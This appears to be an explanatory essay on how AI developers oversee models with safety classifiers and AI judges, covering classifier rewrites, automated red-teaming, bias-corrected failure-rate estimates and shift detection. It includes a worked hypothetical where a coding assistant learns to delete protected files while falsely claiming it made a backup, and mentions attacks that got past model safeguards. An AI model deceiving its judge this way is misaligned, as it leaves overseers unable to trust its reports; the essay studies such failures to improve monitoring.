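*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. They asked internal and outside experts for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the post doesn't include a miss rate.

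Suppose ten people spent four weeks on such a revision. In those 1,600 hours, they could instead read 3,200 flags at 30 minutes each. That would correct at most 3,200 decisions, whereas a better rule improves every later decision of the same kind.

Detailed rules also make it easier to trace errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose rules are divided into fine subcategories. For each kind of harmful request, the developers generate harmful examples and similar harmless ones. When the classifier fails, they can find the subcategory responsible and generate more examples for it. The finished classifier returns only a verdict and a broad category, so its users don't have to deal with the subcategories.

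Automated red-teaming also supplies training examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how the company started with a set of harmful exchanges about hacking, then repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. Attacks that get past the classifier become training data for its next version. The earlier worry that red-teaming tools find many variations of one problem matters less here, because a classifier can learn from all of them.

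A single confirmed finding can change how a model responds to every user. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models could do everything the report described, which means many programmers are putting up with extra blocks for a modest gain in safety.

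### When the judge is consistently wrong

A judge's random errors do limited damage in training. If it misses one failure in ten at random, the nine it catches still discourage every kind of failure. Consistent errors are far more dangerous because the model learns them.

Suppose a company trains its coding assistant against a judge that checks whether the assistant deleted files the user wanted to keep. The judge's one weakness is that it accepts any deletion if the assistant writes that it made a backup first, whether or not it did. At the start, the assistant deletes protected files in 100 of every million sessions and falsely claims a backup in 10 of them, so training rewards those 10 and punishes the other 90.

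| Per million sessions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions that the judge catches | 90 | 5 |
| Deletions hidden by a false claim of a backup | 10 | 20 |
| All deletions | 100 | 25 |
| Share that the judge catches | 90% | 20% |

The numbers after training are invented, but the direction is what one would expect. Failures have fallen by 94% by the judge's count but by only 75% in fact, and most of those that remain involve a lie that the assistant was rewarded for telling. The judge is now a poor test of the assistant because training has removed the failures it could detect. More training would probably make this worse.

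If a judge is too strict and, for example, counts moving a folder as deleting one, the assistant will learn not to move folders even when the user asks. Users will complain, so a company will probably find this problem sooner than the false claims.

A script that checks the disk for the backup would find the cases where it is missing. Reading the judge's flags would not, since the judge doesn't flag these cases, and reading transcripts at random would rarely help, since there are only 20 such cases in a million. Reviewers could also read the transcripts whose scores improved most during training, since a model that has learned to fool the judge will score well on them.

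People can also pass on their own errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human evaluations inherit their biases, such as giving too much weight to authority. If the same reviewers then check the judge, they will miss the errors they share with it. The problem has also occurred in practice, in Anthropic's flawed training exercises, which rewarded cheating until people removed them.

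### Estimating how common a failure is

A company deciding whether a new version is ready for release, or whether a fix has worked, may only need to know how many transcripts contain a failure, not which ones. An AI judge can label every transcript cheaply, but its errors will distort the total. A small random sample read by people avoids this bias but gives only a rough estimate.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues combined the two in a method called prediction-powered inference, which they published in *Science* in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea plainly: accept that the judge is biased, use a small set of human labels to measure the bias, and subtract it. For yes-or-no labels, the estimate is

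estimated rate = AI's rate on all transcripts − (AI's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge reads 100,000 transcripts and flags 3.0% of them. People read a random sample of 1,000 from the full 100,000 without seeing the judge's verdicts. In that sample, the judge flags 3.1% and people find a failure in 2.2%.

| | People find a failure | People find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
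| Judge flags it | 19 | 12 | 31 |
| Judge does not flag it | 3 | 966 | 969 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

The judge's rate on the sample is 0.9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1%.

The sample has to be random. If people had read only flagged transcripts, they would have put the rate at about 1.8%.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance. Using the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), it is

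standard error = √( p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n )

Here p is the judge's rate on all N transcripts, n is the size of the human sample, d is the share of the sample on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the difference between their rates on it. In the example, d is 1.5% and b is 0.9 percentage points. The first term is 0.03 × 0.97 / 100,000, or about 0.0000003. The second is (0.015 − 0.009²) / 1,000, or about 0.0000149. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.0039, or 0.39 percentage points. The human sample alone would have given an estimate of 2.2% with a standard error of 0.46 points.

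The 100,000 AI labels therefore reduce the standard error only slightly. Without the judge, people would have to read about 1,400 transcripts to reach a standard error of 0.39 points, so the judge saves them from reading about 400, or 200 hours of work at 30 minutes each. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on how many transcripts people read. Labelling a million transcripts instead of 100,000 would leave the standard error at 0.39, and halving it would take more than 4,000 human-read transcripts.

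The true rate probably lies between 1.3% and 2.9%, so if the next version had an estimated rate of 1.4%, measured in the same way, the company couldn't be confident that anything had improved. Still, the corrected estimate is far more trustworthy than the judge's own 3.0%, whose small standard error of 0.05 points doesn't account for the bias.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) shows how large that bias can be. It measures how many of the plain-language security rules that developers write for Claude Code have a matching built-in control that would enforce them. An AI classifier put the share at 16.6%. After two people labelled 180 items and resolved their disagreements, the share was 4.4%, so the classifier had overstated it almost fourfold. The classifier found every rule that had a matching control, but about two thirds of the rules it accepted had none.

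The estimate in that study also varied more with the definition of a matching control than with random variation in the sample. Statistical correction adjusts the judge's results to agree with those of the people who read the sample, but it can't establish whether those people used the right definition.

A judge can make an estimate less precise than it would be without one. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, this would happen if the judge and the readers disagreed on more than about 2.1% of items. A refinement called PPI++, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites, avoids this by giving the AI labels less weight when they help less.

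### Where these uses stop

The correction does not work for very rare failures. In the earlier example with a million transcripts, 100 contained a serious failure and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. If people read 1,000 transcripts at random, they have a 90% chance of finding no failures. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, roughly 30 times the true rate of 0.01%.

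Blocking has a related weakness, since one miss can be enough to cause a catastrophic harm. Before testing the system with the probe, Cunningham and colleagues tested one in which a language model screened for a second model. Participants in their bounty programme found no method that fully defeated it, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A low average failure rate is not enough protection if a determined attacker can find an exception and use it repeatedly.

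New kinds of failure escape because nobody has written a rule for them, but software can at least detect that something has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a way to detect when the traffic reaching a safety classifier no longer resembles the traffic it was set up for. Over 800 trials, the method raised an alarm after a real change 91.5% of the time. In 86.8% of the trials, it did so without also raising a false alarm on a comparison stream that had not changed. An alarm shows only that the inputs look different. A person still has to read some of them to find out whether the difference matters, and the alarm may not go off at all when an old type of request produces a new type of failure.

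Some decisions also need a person who can answer for them. A user can rephrase a wrongly blocked request within a minute, but wrongly banning a customer, or telling a hospital that its records have leaked when they haven't, is much harder to undo. Estimates can inform a decision to release a model, but people still have to decide how many failures are acceptable. Anthropic has made some of this judgement manageable by letting security researchers and life scientists apply for access with looser safeguards, so staff assess each applicant once instead of judging every request. This works only while the vetted person and everyone else with access to the account stay trustworthy.

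### Flags that nobody reads

A stored flag that isn't used to block an action, train a model or make an estimate is useful only if someone later has a reason to search for it. In the earlier example, reviewers who read the 1,000 highest-scoring flags each week would leave about 470,000 unread in a year, of which about 1,600 would be real. Suppose an engineer confirms that the assistant selects files by size and ignores the user's exceptions. She can search the stored flags for the same command. If the search returns 500 flags, 100 of them real, she finds one real flag in every five she reads, compared with about one in 300 among all the unread flags.

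By then it may be too late to help the users who lost their files, but the search can still show how long the fault has existed, which versions have it and whom the company should contact. The flags would have been more useful in the week they arrived, so storing them is not a good reason to leave serious ones unread.

The transcripts are usually more useful than the flags because a better model can examine them again, including those the first judge cleared, as Anthropic did when it searched its records for break-ins. If a company keeps only a score and a category, nobody can check whether the flag was right.

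Keeping all data reduces privacy, and many business customers won't accept that. Until a new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Under the new system, customers will store the data on infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. This protects confidential work, but if a failure affects twenty customers, each may see only one case and take it for an accident.
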